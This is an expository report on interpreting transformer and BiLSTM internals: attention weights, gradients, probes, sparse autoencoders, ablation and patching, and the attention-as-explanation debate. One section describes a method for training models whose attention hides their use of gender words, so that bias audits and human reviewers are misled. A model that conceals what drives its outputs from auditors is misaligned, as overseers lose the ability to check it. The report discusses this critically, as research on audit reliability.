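# Interpreting internal quantities of neural networks: stating the operator, assumptions, invariances, scope and failure modes

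## Internal quantities and what a reading of them must state

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. An internal quantity is any number other than the output that someone computes from the network's weights (the values that training fixes), its activations (the values that arise while it processes one input) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as an internal value changes). Interpretability researchers study what happens between input and output, and they report such quantities as explanations, such as that the model called a review negative because of a certain word, or that it looks up a fact in a certain layer. These explanations depend on assumptions beyond the quantity itself. In the best-known case, attention weights, researchers assumed that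 the words with the largest weights matter most to the decision. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that early work rarely stated this assumption.

### The residual stream and the attention head

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by giving each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), then updates the vector at every position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). *Goal Encoding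 in LLMs* (2026) likewise writes the stream after a layer as the stream before it, plus the output of that layer's feedforward network, plus one term for each of its attention heads.

The feedforward network works on one position at a time. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head has learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn each stream vector into a query, a key and a value:

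qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j by a dot product, and divides by the square root of dₖ, the length of the key vectors, because very large scores cause trouble in training:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

A softmax turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Each αᵢⱼ is an attention weight. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the width of the stream:

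headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ,  output at i = headᵢW_O

In a model that reads from left to right, j runs only over positions up to and including i. The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 3 changes the weights to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second position loses more than half its weight although its own score is unchanged. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Position j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼW_O, and the weight αᵢⱼ is only one factor in that product. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) warns that weights alone overlook the size of the vectors they multiply.

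Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, on a stream of 512. Most code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and letting each head add its own term to the stream, so one can describe a single head's contribution or remove it. A final matrix converts the last state of the stream into a score for each possible next token. Setting normalisation aside, Ferrando and colleagues can therefore write each score as a sum with one term per head and one per feedforward network. These terms cover only direct contributions, not any effect a head has through later layers that read its output.

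xⱼ represents a position rather than a word. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) contrasts the initial embedding, which carries no context, with the residual stream in later layers, which has gathered information from other tokens through every earlier attention layer. A weight on "waste" in layer 8 is therefore a weight on the position of "waste", which by then also contains information from other words. The reading point of a quantity is the exact place in the network from which a researcher takes it, such as the keys of one head or the residual stream after layer 8.

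### The older classifiers

The argument over whether attention weights explain anything began with simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTM classifiers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state vector hₜ for each word. A single attention layer on top scores each hidden state, applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights αₜ, and passes the weighted average Σₜ αₜhₜ directly to the output layer, which returns the prediction.

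In the older BiLSTM models, the attention layer computes one set of weights per prediction and uses them to average the hidden states directly, with no separate value vectors and almost no further computation before the answer. A transformer computes many such averages in stacked layers. BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, has 144 heads, each with its own weights for every position, and most of them feed further layers. Bastings and Filippova (2020) mention this difference when they summarise the dispute in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, and it limits how far results on either design apply to the other. In both designs, the weights may apply to vectors that mix information from many words, since a BiLSTM's hidden state may also reflect every word in the text.

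### Other quantities, and two interventions

People interpret gradients as well as attention weights. The gradient of an output with respect to a word's embedding gives how fast the output would change under a tiny change to that embedding. Its length measures sensitivity, which Bastings and Filippova distinguish from the word's actual effect on the prediction. An output can be sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there had little effect.

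A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. Researchers report the probe's accuracy. High accuracy means the property can be recovered from the activations at the point where they were read.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, take an activation vector a and rewrite it as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

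a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the coefficients z at zero for any one token. The directions are the features, and the coefficients are the feature activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, trained its autoencoders to keep two things small at once: the error of the reconstruction and the total of the feature activations. Neither term rewards a feature for meaning anything to a human being. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a person or another model supplies the labels afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active. The textbook-like *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly speaks of "candidate" features, and the caution seems right.

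All of these quantities come from observing the network as it runs or from differentiating it. Researchers can also intervene, by ablation or patching. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and record how the output changes. The simplest version sets the component's activations to zero; another sets them to their average over a dataset. In patching, they replace an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, so a shift points to components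 that handle which landmark it is, whereas zeroing the same activation could disrupt the answer for many reasons.

Interventions can also test a feature. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed a feature associated with Texas and put one associated with California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers got the features from a trained substitute for the model, but they observed the changed answer in the model itself.

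### The number and the reading

Jain and Wallace open with a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier gives it a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a heat map of the attention weights highlights "waste". They write that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the score.

Now suppose that a transformer classifies the same review as negative, and that one of its heads, at the last position, gives a weight of 0.7 (an invented number) to the position of "waste". Anybody with the model and the text can recompute this weight and, barring a bug, will get the same result. "The model classified the review as negative because of 'waste'" is a reading of the number. It implies that the output would have been different, or at least less negative, if the word had been absent or had not had its usual effect.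 The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. The head is one of many, later layers may not use its output, and the vector at that position may depend as much on "time" as on "waste". In the original example, Jain and Wallace could even substitute very different weights and keep the score at 0.01.

Other quantities leave the same gap. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of probes, which measure whether a concept can be decoded from the activations, although researchers often talk as if changing that concept would change the behaviour. Showing that a concept can be decoded does not show that changing it would have this effect.

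### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that authors often conflate the two, and illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

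An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking heat maps, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though every heat map would be false about what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the computation would not need the explanation. "Waste" is a plausible reason to call a review negative, so people accept it easily, but its plausibility is no evidence that the model used it.

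Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, have the same problem even though they produce fluent prose. One copy of a model describes an activation in English, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The match measures the distance between two vectors, so researchers have to check the description by other means.

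Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### Five parts of a defensible reading

To defend a reading, a researcher has to state its operator, assumptions, invariances, scope and failure modes. Published proposals include these requirements separately, under various names. This report groups them for convenience, not to follow a standard. Each one answers a question about the head that gives 0.7 to "waste".

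The operator is the full procedure that turns the network's internals into the reported number. A reported 0.7 could be a single weight from one head at the last position, or an average over heads, layers or positions, and these are different quantities. For ablation, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) mentions three further choices that affect the result and that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution.

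Identification assumptions, or assumptions for short, are the conditions that must hold for the number to settle the claim. For a weight of 0.7 to show that "waste" led to the verdict, at a minimum, the vector at that position must still mainly represent that word, and later layers must use what the head copied from it. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Here it might be the change in the output when a neutral word replaces "waste".

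A quantity is invariant under a change if the change leaves it the same. A reading of the attention weight of 0.7 should state which changes ought to preserve it and whether they do. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behavior. This rotation leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weight is still 0.7, but it generally changes the stream's twelfth coordinate.

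The scope of a reading is the set of inputs, positions, components, training runs and models for which it has been shown to hold. A finding that "waste" matters in one review may not hold for other reviews that contain the word, or for the same review if the classifier is retrained from a different random start. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching results apply only to the prompts tested.

A failure mode is a specific way in which a reading can look right but be wrong. For example, this head might give 0.7 to "waste" even though something else produced the verdict. Another path through the network might already have determined the verdict, or the head might favour rare words whatever the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects more extreme cases, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other common methods return plausible-looking explanations for untrained networks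 with random weights.

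## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Researchers began using attention in language processing around 2014 to improve machine translation. Bastings and Filippova recount that when Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the attention weights of their translation model, each output word often lined up with the source word it translated. Researchers began to read the weights of other models in the same way, and by 2019 heat maps of attention were common in papers on text classification. That year Jain and Wallace tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for the predictions and concluded that they largely were not. Several other groups soon joined the argument.

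### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained BiLSTM models to classify film reviews, tweets, news stories and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

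To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with a ranking by gradient and a ranking by leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when one deletes the word. They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words in the text:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give a τ of 1 and unrelated ones a τ of about 0. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4. Ties aside, the two rankings ordered about 70 per cent of pairs the same way. On 20 Newsgroups, where the classifier separates hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was about 0.1, which corresponds to 55 per cent of pairs. A random ranking would agree on about 50 per cent. Comparing attention with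 leave-one-out scores gave broadly similar figures.

Agreement was much higher when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, so that attention averages word vectors. The average τ with gradients rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on 20 Newsgroups. They suspected that agreement was lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes information across words, which a heat map over single words doesn't show.

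Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a small change in a word while the weights stay as the heat map shows them. This choice is defensible, but it leaves out part of each word's effect. In these models, a word can affect the output through the hidden states that the attention layer averages, and also by changing the weights. Holding the weights fixed blocks the second route. Leave-one-out scores include both routes, since the model recomputes its weights for the shortened text. These scores matched attention no better overall, so the fixed weights probably don't explain the low agreement.

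A long text also contains many irrelevant words, and their near-arbitrary order in any ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should equally reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, with one dataset as an exception. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still rank the top few words correctly, which would be hard to see from a τ computed over the whole text.

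Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. The change was 0.006 for the film review containing "what a waste of time", and it was just as small for many texts in which one word held a large share of the attention. They then searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In the film review, the highlight moved from "waste" to "was", and Jain and Wallace object that the two words cannot both be responsible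 for the score.

The results were the opposite for one task, predicting diabetes from discharge summaries. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output substantially, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in these summaries are nearly enough to identify the diagnosis.

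### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter first replied in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace then revised their paper. In the full reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations as convincing but criticized the substituted weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention cannot be treated as separate from the rest of the model, because the layer that computes the weights is trained together with the encoder before it and the output layer after it. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can supply one explanation of a prediction even if other explanations exist. The average review in IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, has 179 words, so a binary classifier reduces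 179 weights to one number, and it would be surprising if only one set of weights produced that number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the binary classification tasks. The simplest checks whether a classifier needs attention. They trained a version of each model with equal weights on all words and compared its F1 score with the original's. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news stories, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped these last two datasets because, they argued, attention cannot explain a prediction that doesn't need it. 20 Newsgroups had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so those correlations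 come from a task in which the learned weights hardly matter.

Jain and Wallace had also given no baseline for how much attention weights vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds and compared their weights with those of the original. On SST the weights barely changed, so a very different set of weights there goes beyond normal variation between runs. On Diabetes the weights for patients without the diagnosis already varied widely, which makes the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. I would add that this variation also weakens the case for using attention weights as explanations, because if equally good models disagree about the weights, a heat map from one of them may reflect little more than its random seed.

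To test whether the learned weights carry usable information about words, they trained a small network (an MLP) that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights from another source. The table lists its F1 scores beside those of the LSTM classifiers.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, its own weights | MLP, the LSTM's weights | MLP, adversarial weights |
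|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the MLP did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On three datasets, it did much worse with the adversarial weights from the fourth test. On Anemia, where the classifier separates chronic from acute cases, the adversarial weights worked as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to skewed data and a few highly predictive words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the originals than on the other datasets. The experiment is good evidence that learned attention marks informative words, but weaker evidence about how the LSTM used those words, because a different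 network made the predictions.

For the fourth test they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the distance between the predictions of the adversary (a) and the base model (b), KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the reward for moving them apart. This meets the objection about hand-made weights, since one set of trained parameters now has to produce the alternatives for every text. On IMDb an adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. On Diabetes a divergence of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is often easy to manipulate, but that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy.

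The IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the base model did, but the MLP guided by its attention weights scored only 0.700. A BiLSTM can therefore perform well even when its attention weights are a poor guide to the informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that such results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. They maintain that the weights may still provide plausible explanations, and that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not rule out faithful ones.

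### Erased weights and concealed words

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, worked independently of Jain and Wallace and tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer. They did not test how hidden states relate to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the classifier.

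Some of Serrano and Smith's models apply a final layer of attention to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as expected if attention weights indicate importance. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often repeat their evidence, so any one of several sentences is enough to support the decision.

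Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Models that attend to individual words often kept their decision until a large fraction of the words had been removed. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which is a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

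Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, were concerned with audits. De-Arteaga and colleagues had used attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check occupation classifiers for gender bias, and Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could make such a check come out clean. They added a penalty to the training objective,

R = −λ log(1 − A)

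where A is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. The penalty is 0 when those words get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1. Nothing in it stops the model from using the words.

In one task, a BiLSTM labelled biographies as male or female, and the pronouns determined the correct label. An ordinary model put 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns and reached 100 per cent accuracy. With the penalty, that share fell below a millionth of one per cent and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. A model trained on texts without the pronouns reached only 63.3 per cent. In a second task, distinguishing surgeons from other physicians, the penalty reduced attention on gender words from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. In a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added, however, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent, while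 BERT's stayed at about 91 per cent.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the surgeon-or-physician predictions with highlighted words. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, and they rated the highlights nearly as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). Three readers is a small sample, but the training results alone show that an auditor who treats low attention as a lack of influence has to know how the developer trained the model. Those results don't show that attention weights conceal influences in ordinarily trained models.

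### Saliency methods and human readers

Bastings and Filippova questioned the purpose of the debate. In most of the papers, the goal was to find the input words that mattered to a prediction, and the implied reader was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods already do this. Gradient × input takes the dot product of a word's embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. Occlusion blanks out the word and records the change in the output. These methods cover the whole path from words to output, while an attention weight belongs to one point along it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves, which take one backward pass and a line of code.

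They recommend no particular saliency method and acknowledge the methods' weaknesses. Blanking out a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. A list of one score per word also shows little about how words combine. They consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate research subject, separate from the search for important words.

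In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) later derived attention-based and saliency explanations mathematically for a classifier with one attention layer, and they too preferred saliency methods. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the prediction. In one of their examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike every other method they tried. Only gradient × input and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of deleting words, gave any word in that example a negative contribution.

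In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied whether five medical experts found attention helpful. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by study type with help from XLNet, a transformer, with words highlighted according to the model's attention weights. The experts rated the highlighted words low for helpfulness, at best around 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the model's predicted probability averaged above 4. They also preferred shaded backgrounds to bars under the words, although bars show the size of a weight more precisely. The sample is small, and ratings of helpfulness don't measure faithfulness, but the result weakens the fallback position that attention is at least a plausible explanation.

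A larger study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), is less relevant than it sounds because it did not test attention weights. Its "attention based explanations" were heat maps from saliency methods such as LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. The study assigned 180 people to nine groups and found that these explanations did not improve people's trust in the classifier or their ability to predict its mistakes. If anything, this counts against the usefulness of the kind of method that Bastings and Filippova recommend, at least for lay users looking at pictures of birds.

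### What the disagreement was about

Part of the dispute concerned the operator, including how to combine attention heads. For the surgeon-or-physician task, Pruthi and colleagues report that ordinary BERT put 13.9 per cent of its attention on gender words when they averaged over heads, and 99.7 per cent when they used the head with the highest share. An auditor could conclude that the model nearly ignores gender or attends to almost nothing else, depending on a choice that is rarely reported with a heat map. The length of the vectors being weighted also matters. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to pronouns in a model with no recurrence, the pronouns' embeddings grew longer during training, which offset their tiny weights. Researchers have since proposed operators that account for vector length or follow attention through several layers.

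Treating the weight at a position as a weight on the word there assumes that the vector at that position still represents that word. Evidence from different groups shows that attention is a much better guide to words when this holds. Serrano and Smith found that decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder, when attention ranked items about as well as gradients did. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero in their manipulated BiLSTM, it still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had carried the information to other positions. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the model without recurrence.

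Both original parties accepted the correlation tests, but these tests assume that one of the two measures being compared is already nearly right. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that agreement between the measures indicates quality only under that condition. For this reason, Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of explanation methods, rejected agreement as a criterion. A τ of 0.4 therefore shows that attention and gradients differ, but not which of them is wrong.

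The main open disagreement was about uniqueness. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) takes a middle position. It argues that a prediction that survives a change of weights is not necessarily a bad sign, since the model is unlikely to arrive at those other weights by itself. But it also argues that a prediction that changes easily favours interpretability, because fewer explanations remain possible. How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. The claim that the model relied on "waste" and on no other word fails if another set of weights would do equally well. The weaker claim that the model relied on "waste", among other things, can survive, but it still needs evidence that the word contributed, which a heat map doesn't supply.

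Much of the rest of the dispute was about scope. Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about recurrent classifiers. Vashishth and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, objected that attention matters far more in tasks with two sequences, such as translation. The translation experiments of Pruthi and colleagues support this: equal weights lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 18.5. Yet training with the penalty cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent and lowered BLEU by less than one point. A model may therefore need its attention layer but still perform well when the weights do not fall where a reader expects.

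### From attention maps to attention heads

In a transformer, researchers can also ablate individual heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove many heads from trained models with little loss, and could reduce some layers to a single head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its BLEU score by 0.15. The heads with specialised, often linguistically recognisable roles were pruned last, so a readable attention pattern can be a useful clue to a head's importance.

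Kadem and Zheng describe this work as a move from observing attention to intervening on it. Their account is broadly right, but they get some details of the history wrong. They credit Serrano and Smith with comparing importance scores across BERT heads, but Serrano and Smith tested no BERT model and listed multi-head attention among the variants they had not examined. They also say Wiegreffe and Pinter used head ablation to validate attention, but Wiegreffe and Pinter worked with LSTM classifiers and ablated no heads.

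An attention head can have a striking map and do little, and one reason is that softmax makes its weights sum to 1. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. In that model, the number of removable heads is close to the number of heads minus the number of hidden features, so with eight heads and two features, about six heads are superfluous.

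Experiments on trained transformers have found clear mismatches between a head's attention map and the effect of ablating the head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. Both concentrate their weights on a few positions to the same degree, yet ablating one has a large effect and ablating the other has almost none. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in the Pythia language models. Many of the heads with the largest ablation effects, especially early in training, had uninformative maps in which every position attends to the first token. The researchers excluded these heads to concentrate on interpretable ones. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a reader who saw only the remaining maps would overestimate how well maps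 and effects agree.

The same mismatch appears between positions. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer that reads a sequence of numbers from number theory, with one position for each index. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when positions were patched one at a time, the prime 31 had the largest effect, despite receiving near-zero attention in the tabulated head, and 11 was not among the top ten. The attention weights correctly showed that prime positions matter, but not which ones.

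These interventions show that concentrated attention is not enough to make a head important, and that a head or position can be important without an informative attention map. This is a narrower claim than the one in Jain and Wallace's title. Removing a whole head also doesn't test the importance of the particular words it attends to. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines interventions with attention weights. It scores each token by multiplying the effect of patching a head by the head's attention to that token and by the length of the token's value vector, then averaging over examples. A head with no causal effect therefore contributes nothing to the score, whatever its attention map looks like. The method assumes that a head's effect divides among tokens in proportion to the product of attention and value-vector length, and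 patching the whole head does not test that assumption.

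## Specifying the operator: how the number is computed

Multiplying patching effect, attention weight and value-vector length gives one of many scores that a researcher could compute from the same run of a model. Leaving out a factor, or reading the network one step earlier, can reverse the ranking of the tokens, even with a single head and three tokens.

### One head, three tokens

Suppose that a head, at one position, gives tokens A, B and C attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only the component of each value vector along one direction, say the direction that raises the score for "negative". These components are 0.1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C, so the head's output in that direction is

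0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37

| Quantity | A | B | C | Order by size | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A, B, C | How does the head divide its attention? |
| Contribution (weight × value) | +0.07 | +0.40 | −0.10 | B, C, A | How much of the present output does the token supply? |
| Change in output when one deletes the token and renormalises the other weights | +0.63 | −0.41 | +0.15 | A, B, C | What would the head output if it could not attend to the token? |

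A contributes the least to the output because its value is close to zero, but it has 70 per cent of the attention weight, and B and C share the other 30 per cent. Deleting A raises their weights to 2/3 and 1/3 and the output to 1.00. In general, deleting token j and renormalizing the remaining weights changes the output o by αⱼ(o − vⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ). Deleting a heavily weighted token therefore has a large effect whenever its value is far from the current output, even if that value is zero.

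These rankings are all correct, but each supports a different claim. The weights support "this head attends mostly to A", and the contributions support "this head's output comes mostly from B". Only the deletion supports the claim that A holds the output down. The deletion keeps the other tokens' scores and values fixed, whereas removing a word from a real text would change them. The word "ablated" is also ambiguous, because setting A's value to zero without changing the weights lowers the output by 0.07, while removing A before the softmax raises it by 0.63.

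### Five choices

Specifying the operator starts with the reading point. In the three-token head, the gradient of the output with respect to A's attention weight is A's value, +0.1. Moving the reading point back one operation, to A's score before the softmax, changes the gradient to 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.37), or about −0.19. The sign changes because a higher score for A takes weight away from B and C, which lowers the output overall.

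The choice of reading point matters just as much in full-size models. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that can be set to zero without harming the model. They compared twelve scores computed from a head's attention weights, value vectors or output. When each score's threshold was set to flag about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar flagged sets shared only 58 per cent of the heads in their union. One score was the average attention weight on the first token, which earlier work had used to find "dormant" heads. It flagged fewer than 19 per cent of the heads flagged by each of the other scores, except for a rescaled version of itself.

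They then zeroed the flagged heads in 14 models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They could zero an average of 4.6 per cent of heads using first-token weight, and 12.2 per cent using the best of the other scores for each model, while staying within 1 per cent of the original accuracy. Picking the best of eleven scores per model somewhat inflates the second figure, but one score, the average length of a head's output relative to others in its layer, was the single best in eight of the 14 models.

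The next choice is how to transform the raw numbers before reporting them. Researchers may drop signs, rescale, clip, smooth or apply a threshold. Taking absolute values hides that B raises the output and C lowers it. Rescaling can change which components stand out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B a value vector of length 1.0 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. When they divided the first-token weight by the layer average, only about 61 per cent of the flagged heads were the same as before.

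The researcher must also choose a replacement value if the operator removes something, or a baseline (a reference input) if it compares the real input with another.

Most published numbers are also averages over heads, layers or positions. An average over heads can hide a single head that attends almost only to gender words, as in Pruthi and colleagues' BERT model. The choice of positions also affects the result. The two scores that shared 58 per cent of their heads in Llama-3.1-8B both measured the length of a head's output, one at the last position and the other averaged over all positions. A multiple-choice test reads the answer at the last position, but a head with almost no output there may still have a large output at other positions.

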